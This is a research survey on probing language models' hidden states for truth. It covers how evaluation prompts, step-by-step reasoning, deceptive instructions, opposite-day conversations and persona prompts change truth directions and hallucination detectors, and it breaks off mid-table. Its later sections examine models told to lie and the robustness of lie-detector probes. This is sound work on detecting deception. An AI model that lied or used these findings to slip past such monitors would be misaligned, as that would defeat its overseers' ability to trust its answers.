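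Transfer between sentence forms improved less evenly. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In the 7B model, the instruction raised the neural probe's accuracy from 0.486 to 0.735 on negated statements and from 0.520 to 0.753 on "and" statements. On "or" statements, accuracy rose only from 0.503 to 0.533, barely better than guessing. The simple probe reached only 0.555 on negated statements, even with the instruction.

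The benefit seems to disappear when a probe doesn't have to work across topics. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested 16 detection methods on the same datasets of answers written by models. On question answering, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.820 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 0.810 for Azaria and Mitchell's network without an instruction. PRISM did worse than that network on the other three models, including Qwen3-8B, where it scored 0.737 against 0.809. This is compatible with the original results, because a probe trained on the same kind of question it is tested on doesn't need topics to share a direction. The benchmark also averages hidden states over the answer's tokens by default. If it did this for PRISM, it would miss any effect that appears only after the answer, when the model can judge it.

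### Truth directions with and without an instruction

Poulis and colleagues tested whether the truth direction stays the same when they added an instruction to the statement. Their plain template is the statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their main instruction puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They also tried a request for "TRUE or FALSE", the question "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?", and an instruction that refers to arithmetic.

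The statements increase in difficulty. The simplest factual ones give a single fact about a city, its negation, or two facts joined by "and". Harder ones involve counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and then counting over five cities. The hardest give counts for two countries over six cities. The arithmetic statements use one, two or three operations. Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last token for every task, template and layer. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

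In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another but had little similarity to the direction for statements given without an instruction. For the three simplest kinds of factual statement, the directions with and without an instruction were almost at right angles. For arithmetic and counting, these two directions became more similar in the last layers.

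A probe trained on bare statements is therefore unreliable when the prompt contains an instruction. When Poulis and colleagues applied such probes to instructed prompts without refitting them, performance on single facts and their negations fell sharply at some layers. Performance was consistently much worse on counting statements, while on arithmetic it declined but did not collapse. Probes refitted to the instructed prompts could still separate true from false, but often only at later layers than before, especially for counting over two cities. In some cases, their best performance was also lower than without an instruction.

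Instructions helped probes transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without an instruction and 1.0 with one. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred poorly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with a general one. The instruction that refers to arithmetic helped less. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from counting statements to simple facts, so the tasks that benefit depend on the model family.

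No instruction made probes trained on simple facts work on the harder counting statements, in any of the four models. Even probes trained on the counting task had an AUROC of about 0.8 for lists of three to five cities, compared with close to 1 for lists of two. With two cities, the model can verify "exactly 2" by checking both facts, but with three it must keep track of how many match. An instruction may not help if the model hasn't fully worked out whether the statement is true by the end of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues didn't record the models' answers, so their results can't show whether the models would have judged these statements correctly.

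### Control templates

Adding an instruction also adds words, and in these templates it changes the last token from a full stop to a colon. Poulis and colleagues controlled for both. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference to the truth direction in the layers where truth is readable. To control for the added words, they tried a nonsense sentence and a neutral request of the same length as the instruction.

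| Before the statement | "Answer:" after it | Similarity to the plain truth direction | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Yes | Low | Better from arithmetic to simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | No | High | Not reported |
| "Read the following sentence." | Yes | Low, but higher than with the instruction | Like bare statements |
| "Green table running bright." | Yes | Low, but higher than with the instruction | Like bare statements |

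These controls show that part of the turn in the truth direction has nothing to do with judging truth, since a nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" also causes it. The better transfer, however, does seem to require asking the model to judge the statement. That request alone has little effect on the direction if the probe reads the end of the statement, before the point where the model would answer. The study doesn't include a template with "Answer:" but nothing before the statement, which would show how much of the turn comes from that word alone.

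### How the two studies fit together

In PRISM, Zhang and colleagues compared topics under the same prompt and found that their truth directions became more alike. Poulis and colleagues later compared prompts for the same task and found that the directions turned away from where they were. The two results are consistent, since both would follow if an instruction turned the truth directions of several topics towards a common direction.

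In PRISM, the angle between the directions for cities and inventions fell from 75 degrees to 31, so at least one of the two must have turned by 22 degrees or more. PRISM benefits from this because it retrains the probe on statements that come with the instruction. A probe trained on bare statements could get worse if it were applied unchanged to prompts with an instruction.

The studies differ on how much an instruction could improve a probe's accuracy. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, probes transferred well among simple kinds of factual statement with or without an instruction. PRISM's accuracy without one was much lower, possibly because it used older models, a fixed layer or training data on a single topic. Its gain of roughly 20 points for the simple probe is therefore a poor guide to how much an instruction would help with a newer model and a well-chosen layer.

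### The coming "Yes" or "No"

With an evaluation instruction, all of these results could also be explained by the probe reading the model's upcoming answer. If the model is about to answer "Yes" to true statements and "No" to false ones, its last hidden state must contain the difference between the two words. That difference would be similar for statements about cities, inventions and sums. This explanation would also account for why the truth direction changes so little when "Answer:" is missing.

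Such a signal would still help detect fabricated answers, because the model's next word reflects its judgment of the statement. But the instruction would then have prompted a new judgment rather than made existing information about truth easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes judge truth more accurately than the model's own answers. They compared the probabilities that LLaMA2-7B-Chat gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next token, and took the more likely one as its answer. These answers were right 61.7% of the time, while the probes reached 75% to 77% at the last layer when the prompt included an instruction. The researchers concluded that the model's hidden states contain information about truth that doesn't appear in its responses.

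The comparison isn't decisive, because the model may tend to give one of the two words a higher probability whatever the statement. Suppose that the logarithm of the probability ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for true statements and on 1 for false ones. "Yes" is then more likely for almost every statement, and accuracy is 58%. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 2 would raise accuracy to 84%. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cutoff for two other baselines that use token probabilities, but not for this one.

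Li and colleagues provide a comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold, although they used a different prompt and answers the models had written. In one of their methods, they ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and use the probability of "False" as a score.

| Model (question answering) | Model's own true/false judgment: AUROC | PRISM probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.716 | 0.820 |
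| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.769 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.710 |

The probe did better than the model's own answer on both Llama models and worse on both Qwen models, even though only the probe had been trained on labelled examples. Hidden states therefore do not always outperform the model's answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a stronger baseline that combines several kinds of information about the output. Adding hidden states to that baseline raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a task about whether identifiers exist.

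Other experiments suggest that a probe can detect more than the model's next word. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on 80 causal questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained on questions that agree with common sense was applied unchanged to these 80. In eight models, it recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' "Yes" or "No" was right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Passing hidden states from the probe's layer directly through the model's output step gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time.

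This gap is too large for the probe to be reading only the word the model is about to produce. But Ding and Zhang don't rule out that a bias toward one word contributed to the poor answers. Always answering "No" would have scored 52.5% on their questions, which matches the top of the models' range. The probe also recovers what the prompt implies, which in these questions conflicts with real-world facts.

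A more direct approach is to remove the answer word from the hidden state. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) deleted the direction that distinguishes the two answer tokens in the model's output step, then refitted the probe. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's score fell only from 0.998 to 0.997. This weakens the alternative explanation but does not exclude it, because information about the coming answer could remain in other directions, particularly at earlier layers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When a model reasoned step by step, probes placed just before it mentioned a possible answer recovered that mention much more accurately than the final answer.

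Across Poulis and colleagues' templates, the truth directions were similar whether the instruction called for "TRUE" or "Yes", so the probe probably doesn't depend on one particular word. It could still depend on whether the coming answer is affirmative. Asking "Is the following statement false?" would test this, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No". No instruction in either study reverses the question this way.

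### Choosing a prompt for a probe

PRISM picks an instruction from a list of ordinary sentences, while *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) learns the prompt through training. The method inserts extra vectors, usually three to ten, into the model's input. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the vectors together with the probe's weights to best separate correct from wrong answers. The vectors act like words in the prompt but needn't correspond to real words.

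Probes used with learned prompts beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, on answers that Qwen3 models wrote to trivia, mathematics and medical questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. But the learned prompts did not make the probe transfer well to new datasets. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on the third with Gemma 3 12B, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for the ordinary probe. Optimising a prompt for one kind of question can improve the probe on that kind without giving different kinds a common truth direction.

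Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, warns against relying on any single wording. The study concerns a different concept, whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and compares 36 pairs of prompts across ten models. Probe directions from the same pair of prompts but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.37. Larger models appeared either more or less aware of being tested, depending on the wording. Adding prompts made comparisons between models much more reliable, while adding test items barely helped.

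The low similarity between wordings may not carry over to truth directions. In Noël's design, one prompt announces a test and the other suggests ordinary use, so any difference in their wording becomes part of the direction. When a model is asked to judge statements, the true and false ones come with the same instruction, so much of the wording's effect cancels out. This could be why Poulis and colleagues found such similar truth directions under different instructions. Wording still affects how well a probe performs. Across PRISM's ten nearly synonymous instructions, the simple probe's accuracy ranged from 0.693 to 0.775. That spread is large enough to change the ranking of two detection methods if each is tested with only one instruction.

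## Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer

A prompt can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This usually makes answers more accurate, but it complicates any comparison between true and fabricated ones. Unlike an evaluation instruction, a reasoning prompt often changes the answers, so the model gets a different set of questions wrong. The model's final hidden state also follows a long text that the model wrote itself.

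Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that reasoning makes wrong answers rarer but often harder to detect. The drop in detection performance is clearest for methods that use token probabilities or ask the model to judge its own answer. In studies of reasoning models, probes trained on hidden states can still predict whether an answer is right, although much of their accuracy may reflect the difficulty of the question.

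### Multiple-choice questions

Cheng and colleagues compared direct answers with three reasoning prompts. One adds "Think about it step by step", another asks which subproblems the model must solve first, and the third asks for several steps that each do as much as possible. The models included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The distilled model normally reasons before every answer, so the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block to get direct answers.

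The detector in this test is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | AUROC, direct | AUROC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
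| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

AUROC also fell in all of these cases with the other two prompts. The best-known figure, Llama's fall in AUROC on ARC-Challenge, is one of the least certain. On the test's 1,172 questions, Llama gave about 111 wrong answers when answering directly and only 27 after reasoning. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the fall of 0.086 is about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. Llama's fall on MMLU is less than half as large, but MMLU has 14,042 questions, and the fall is about four standard errors.

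### Eight detectors on open questions and summaries

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues had four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answer open questions from HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA and summarise news articles. They judged the answers both by matching text and by similarity of meaning, and applied eight detectors that need no training.

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
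|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 64 of 96 |
| In-Context Sharpness | Token probabilities, adjusted by how activations spread over the context | 68 of 96 |
| Verbalized certainty | The confidence that the model states when asked | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's judgment of whether other sampled answers support this one | 68 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | Contradictions between the answer and 20 other samples | 56 of 96 |
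| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states across 15 sampled answers | 48 of 96 |
| Hidden Score | Spread of hidden states across the tokens of one answer | 53 of 96 |
| Attention Score | Attention patterns within one answer | 41 of 96 |

In total, AUROC fell in 440 of 726 comparisons (61%). The paper gives the total as 768, but it reports no figures for verbalized certainty on the summaries or in the R1 model.

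If reasoning had no effect on a detector, its AUROC would fall in about half the comparisons. For the last three detectors in the table, it fell in 142 of 288, or 49%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on internal states are among the more vulnerable, but they include perplexity, which is calculated from token probabilities, in this category. In-Context Sharpness uses hidden states, but its AUROC almost always differs from perplexity's by less than a point. The results are therefore weaker evidence that reasoning reduces the separation in hidden states than that it makes token probabilities less informative.

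None of these detectors measures separation along a truth direction either. EigenScore and the Hidden Score measure how widely hidden states spread, regardless of direction. Cheng and colleagues left out trained probes, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, because such probes generalize poorly across tasks.

The published AUROCs also seem to hide reversals in how detectors rank answers. None is below 0.5, although dozens are within 0.02 of it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Hidden Score correlates positively with correctness on HaluEval and negatively on the news summaries, yet its AUROC is above 0.5 on both. This suggests that the experimenters flipped any ranking that would have scored below 0.5. If so, a detector whose ranking reversed after reasoning could appear unchanged.

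Some of the labels are doubtful too. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the step-by-step prompt raised the share of answers judged correct from 40% to 77% by meaning, but only from 30% to 37% by text matching. The subproblems prompt gave 39% by meaning and 37% by text matching. The two reasoning prompts differ greatly on only one measure, so the difference probably reflects how the answers were worded.

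### Overconfidence or harder errors

Cheng and colleagues favour the explanation that reasoning makes a model confident in whatever it concludes. The model predicts its answer from the question and its own reasoning, so an argument for a wrong option makes that option more probable. On ARC-Challenge, the entropy of the R1 model's probabilities over the options (a measure of how evenly they are spread) fell by 93%. But AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so higher confidence lowers it only if wrong answers also move up the ranking relative to right ones.

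Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found some evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave seven models the same MMLU questions with a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step prompt raised confidence in all seven, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. In one example, a model's reasoning contradicted the correct option, but the model still chose that option, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it answered directly. Confidence in right answers was already higher, however, so it had less room to rise. The larger increase for wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

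The fall in AUROC could also come from a change in which answers are wrong. Suppose that 99 of Llama's 111 direct errors on ARC-Challenge were easy to spot, each with a 0.89 chance of ranking below a randomly chosen right answer, and that the other 12 were harder, each with a 0.63 chance. The overall AUROC would be 0.86. If reasoning corrected 84 of the easy errors and left the rest of the ranking unchanged, the AUROC for the remaining 27 errors would be 0.77. In this hypothetical case, AUROC falls as much as observed even though the signal for each remaining error is the same.

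Some errors are hard for every kind of detector. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that combine facts about two scientists, which models can get wrong even when they can recall each fact separately. Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached an AUROC of 0.657 on these questions, and detectors based on uncertainty reached 0.528 to 0.580.

But some of the errors that remain after reasoning are new. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without reasoning and found that reasoning also turns some right answers wrong. In one of Cheng and colleagues' results, AUROC fell without any net reduction in errors. With the step-by-step prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, judged by meaning, went from 85.6% to 85.2%, while the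 AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.793 to 0.750.

To decide between the explanations, researchers could ask every question with both prompts and keep only the questions the model gets right both times or wrong both times. The right and wrong groups would then contain the same questions under both prompts. If AUROC still fell after reasoning, the signal itself would be weaker. If it stayed the same, the overall fall would come from the change in which answers are wrong. A stricter test would keep only questions where the model picks the same option both times, since it can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

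Fu and colleagues did restrict their data in this stricter way, but they measured calibration instead of AUROC. Calibration got worse in all seven models, so reasoning can produce overconfidence even when the answers don't change. This favours Cheng and colleagues' explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because calibration can worsen while AUROC stays the same. The result also applies only to token probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence that models state in words, and found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.

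### Probes on the hidden states of reasoning models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained the kind of probe that Cheng and colleagues left out. A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers, checking or replacing each one before giving a final answer. The researchers split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", labelled each intermediate answer as right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict that label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part.

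For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same distilled model that Cheng and colleagues used, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.84 on the harder MATH problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K but 0.63 on the logic puzzles. The probes could also predict correctness before the model had written an intermediate answer. Their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning and peaked at 79%.

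These results don't conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because the questions are different, the probes learn from labelled examples, and there is no condition in which the model answers without reasoning. An AUROC of 0.84 after reasoning doesn't show whether the separation was larger or smaller before reasoning. The closest comparison is with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe performed much worse on MATH than it did with the distilled model. If anything, this suggests that hidden states become more informative with training in long reasoning. But the comparison is between two models instead of two prompts, and the instruction-tuned model also wrote out short solutions.

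After a model reasons step by step, a probe on its hidden states can detect errors much better than token probabilities can. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. It reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.676 for the probability of the whole solution. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe reached 0.852.

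### Correctness or difficulty

These probes, too, may be detecting hard problems instead of errors. To check, Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B try 50 problems five times each. On the 18 problems with both right and wrong attempts, the probe gave the wrong ones higher error scores on average. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the right attempts had higher average scores on 14 such problems, but the difference was not significant.

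The probe was also little help in choosing between solutions to the same problem. When it picked one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. Most of the 0.953 probably comes from telling different problems apart, rather than solutions to the same problem.

Other studies also find a weaker signal within problems. *HSRM* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.631 and 0.657 for Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with thinking mode switched off. It also notes that a hidden state in the middle of reasoning may reflect a temporary mistake that the model later corrects.

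*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, predicted whether the model would answer logic questions correctly. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Question difficulty does not fully explain the probe's performance, though, because the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question.

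Much of this information may also be visible in the text. In Kirin's experiment, a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that many detectors applied to reasoning depend more on features of the final answer than on the reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

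Subhnil and colleagues also had the models continue from many points in each failed attempt to see whether they could still reach the right answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 47% of failures as probably correct when continuations could still reach the right answer up to the end of the attempt, and 81% when a single step had made the right answer unreachable. The probe was worst at catching errors the model was already committed to, much as Cheng and colleagues' explanation would predict.

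Yet the hidden states still contained information that could distinguish the two kinds of failure. A second probe, which used the same layers but was trained on how often continuations from failed attempts succeeded, ranked the two kinds in the opposite order. The probes differed in both design and training labels, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

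## Instructions and conversations that call for false answers

Evaluation instructions and reasoning prompts ask for correct answers, so the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for. Other experiments separate the two by instructing the model to lie, giving it a character with false beliefs, or putting it in a conversation where it has already made false claims. Researchers can then test whether a truth direction tracks which answers are true or which answers fit the context.

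In many of these experiments, a truth direction learned from ordinary questions weakens or reverses. Some probes can still identify the correct answer even when the model outputs the opposite.

### Honest and deceptive prompts

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave seven models factual statements and asked them to label each "True" or "False". The honest prompt described an honest assistant and asked it to assess the statement correctly. The deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant and asked it to assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral prompt only asked for an assessment.

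| Model (simple affirmative statements) | Accuracy, honest prompt | Accuracy, deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 92% |

Long and colleagues conclude that all the models readily follow the deceptive prompt, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reversed most of their answers. The analysis of hidden states covers these two models. Mistral's answers barely changed. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on nearly every set of statements, as it would if it almost always gave the same answer.

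Long and colleagues trained probes for each layer and each prompt on the hidden state just before the answer. They labeled each statement with the answer the prompt called for, so a false statement under the deceptive prompt was labeled "True". On the simple statements, the probes did best near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. In the paper's layer-by-layer averages for Llama, the better of two probe types peaked at 84% accuracy under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 80% under the deceptive one.

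Long and colleagues infer that the model's factual signal persists when it is told to lie, and that later layers only change which word it outputs. They base this on the claim that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the boundaries could differ. The labels are also ambiguous. Swapping "True" and "False" throughout a dataset reverses the direction that a logistic regression learns and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so when the model is told to lie, a probe for the instructed answer is also a probe for the truth with its sign reversed. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the hidden states contain the fact, the answer the model is about to give, or both.

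A frozen probe can show whether the direction itself reverses. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports testing probes trained on LLaMA-2-70b-chat under an honest prompt when the model was prompted to lie, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of the probes transferred well, some with about 90% accuracy, and the truth directions for the two prompts were very similar. In deeper layers, the directions diverged until they were opposite. The model may first estimate whether the statement is true and then negate the result at around layers 19 to 23. These findings support Long and colleagues' claim about the early layers better than Long and colleagues' own probes do.

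Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers in the hidden state.

In Llama, the average features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The averages under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The amount of rewording can't explain this difference, because the deceptive prompt changes only a few words of the honest one, while the neutral prompt drops a whole clause. In Gemma, the largest shift came later, around layer 21.

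These averages combine true and false statements, so they don't measure the separation between the two. They show that the hidden states reflect the instruction to deceive, but true and false statements could have moved together, moved apart or swapped positions. The individual features that Long and colleagues link to deception have the same limitation. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, so it is a good indicator of the prompt but not necessarily of whether a statement is true.

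### Opposite day and the margin score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the separation more directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote sets of yes/no questions for which "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. Some questions are about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, or about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Others relate to the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

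For every question, they put "Yes" and then "No" in the model's turn and read the hidden state at that word each time. This gave them hidden states for both the correct and the wrong answer, whichever the model would have chosen. They trained a logistic regression on the general questions to find the truth direction, which they call factuality. The main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

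Their margin score adds up the differences between correct and wrong answers over a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. Suppose a set has two questions. Before a conversation, the correct answers score 2 and 1 and both wrong answers score −1, so the margin is 3 + 2 = 5. After the conversation, the correct answers score −2 and 0 and the wrong answers score 1 and −1, so the margin is −3 + 1 = −2.

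The margin can be negative even if some questions haven't reversed. In this example, the correct answer to the second question still scores higher, but the first question's reversal outweighs it. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the margin unchanged, which is useful because all answers, correct or not, drifted towards "not factual" after one of the conversations in the study.

Lampinen and colleagues first tested a short scripted exchange. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers follow, including one that says the Earth is larger than the sun. Accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples, so wrong answers looked more factual than correct ones. A direction trained on ethical questions reversed in the same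 way.

The direction may never have represented factuality alone. In ordinary conversation, the correct answer is also the expected one, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that training labels that don't distinguish the two are enough to produce such a reversal. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling answers by factual correctness in both cases. A direction that only followed the expected answer would now misclassify the opposite-day examples. The researchers used the retrained direction in all their later factuality experiments.

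### Conversations that reverse some answers

The retrained direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both to Gemma as if it had produced them, and asked the test questions at several points.

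By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about that conversation's topic but roughly unchanged for general facts. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions (Gemma 3 27B) | Accuracy, no conversation | Accuracy, after consciousness conversation | Accuracy, after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Model identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
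| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Relevance to the conversation may not fully explain the difference between topic questions and general facts. Gemma initially answered the topic questions less reliably, so those answers may have been easier to change. The correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is also open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its questions should be less ambiguous, but initial accuracy was lowest on that topic. The opposite day example shows that answers to well-known facts can also reverse, at least along the original direction.

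The reversal also occurs when the model writes its own replies instead of being given someone else's text. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation, changing them only as needed to fit its replies. The reversal on the topic questions was similar.

The margin can change quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth after a few turns, depending on whose turn it was. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been undergoing an evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the model criticizes them. This moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, but not above zero. The margin for general facts unexpectedly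 fell while accuracy on them remained at 95%, which shows that the margin can change without a matching change in the answers.

Text framed as fiction changed the hidden states far less than the conversations did. In two tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the hidden states for questions on that topic. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the tested model, changed them somewhat more. However, the comparison rests on only two stories, and the conversations also differ from them by including repeated exchanges in which the model itself makes the false claims.

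The reversals also seem to depend on model size. They were similar but somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, while the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may process the context less well. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but they did not test it on the conversations because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, which was not a reliable starting point for measuring a reversal.

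The problem also occurred with a different method for finding the direction. Lampinen and colleagues tried the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for consistent answers without using truth labels. They kept the directions from the 70 of 100 runs that classified general facts well without a conversation. After a conversation, these directions often performed at or below chance on the topic questions, and many also failed on general facts.

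### Steering at different points in a conversation

A reversed direction could also affect steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its answers. Lampinen and colleagues looked in the hidden state just before the answer for a direction that predicts whether "Yes" is correct. Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras or consciousness. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely on chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely on consciousness questions.

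Testing the intervention only in short prompts, or only in the consciousness conversation, would therefore have given the wrong idea of its effect after the chakras conversation. But this experiment doesn't show that the reversed factuality direction causes Gemma's false answers, because steering used hidden states from before the answer, while the margin comes from the answer itself.

### The same answers under a persona prompt

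A persona prompt describes a character for the model to play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used 15 characters whose views contradict basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts are short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and none directly states the false answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly in character.

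Comparing these answers directly would have the same problem as Duan and colleagues' confidence-prompt experiment, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a further comparison, they placed the same two answers after the assistant prompt, so that only the prompt differed between the two comparisons.

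| Training data for the probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | AUROC, assistant prompt | AUROC, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.976 | 0.885 |
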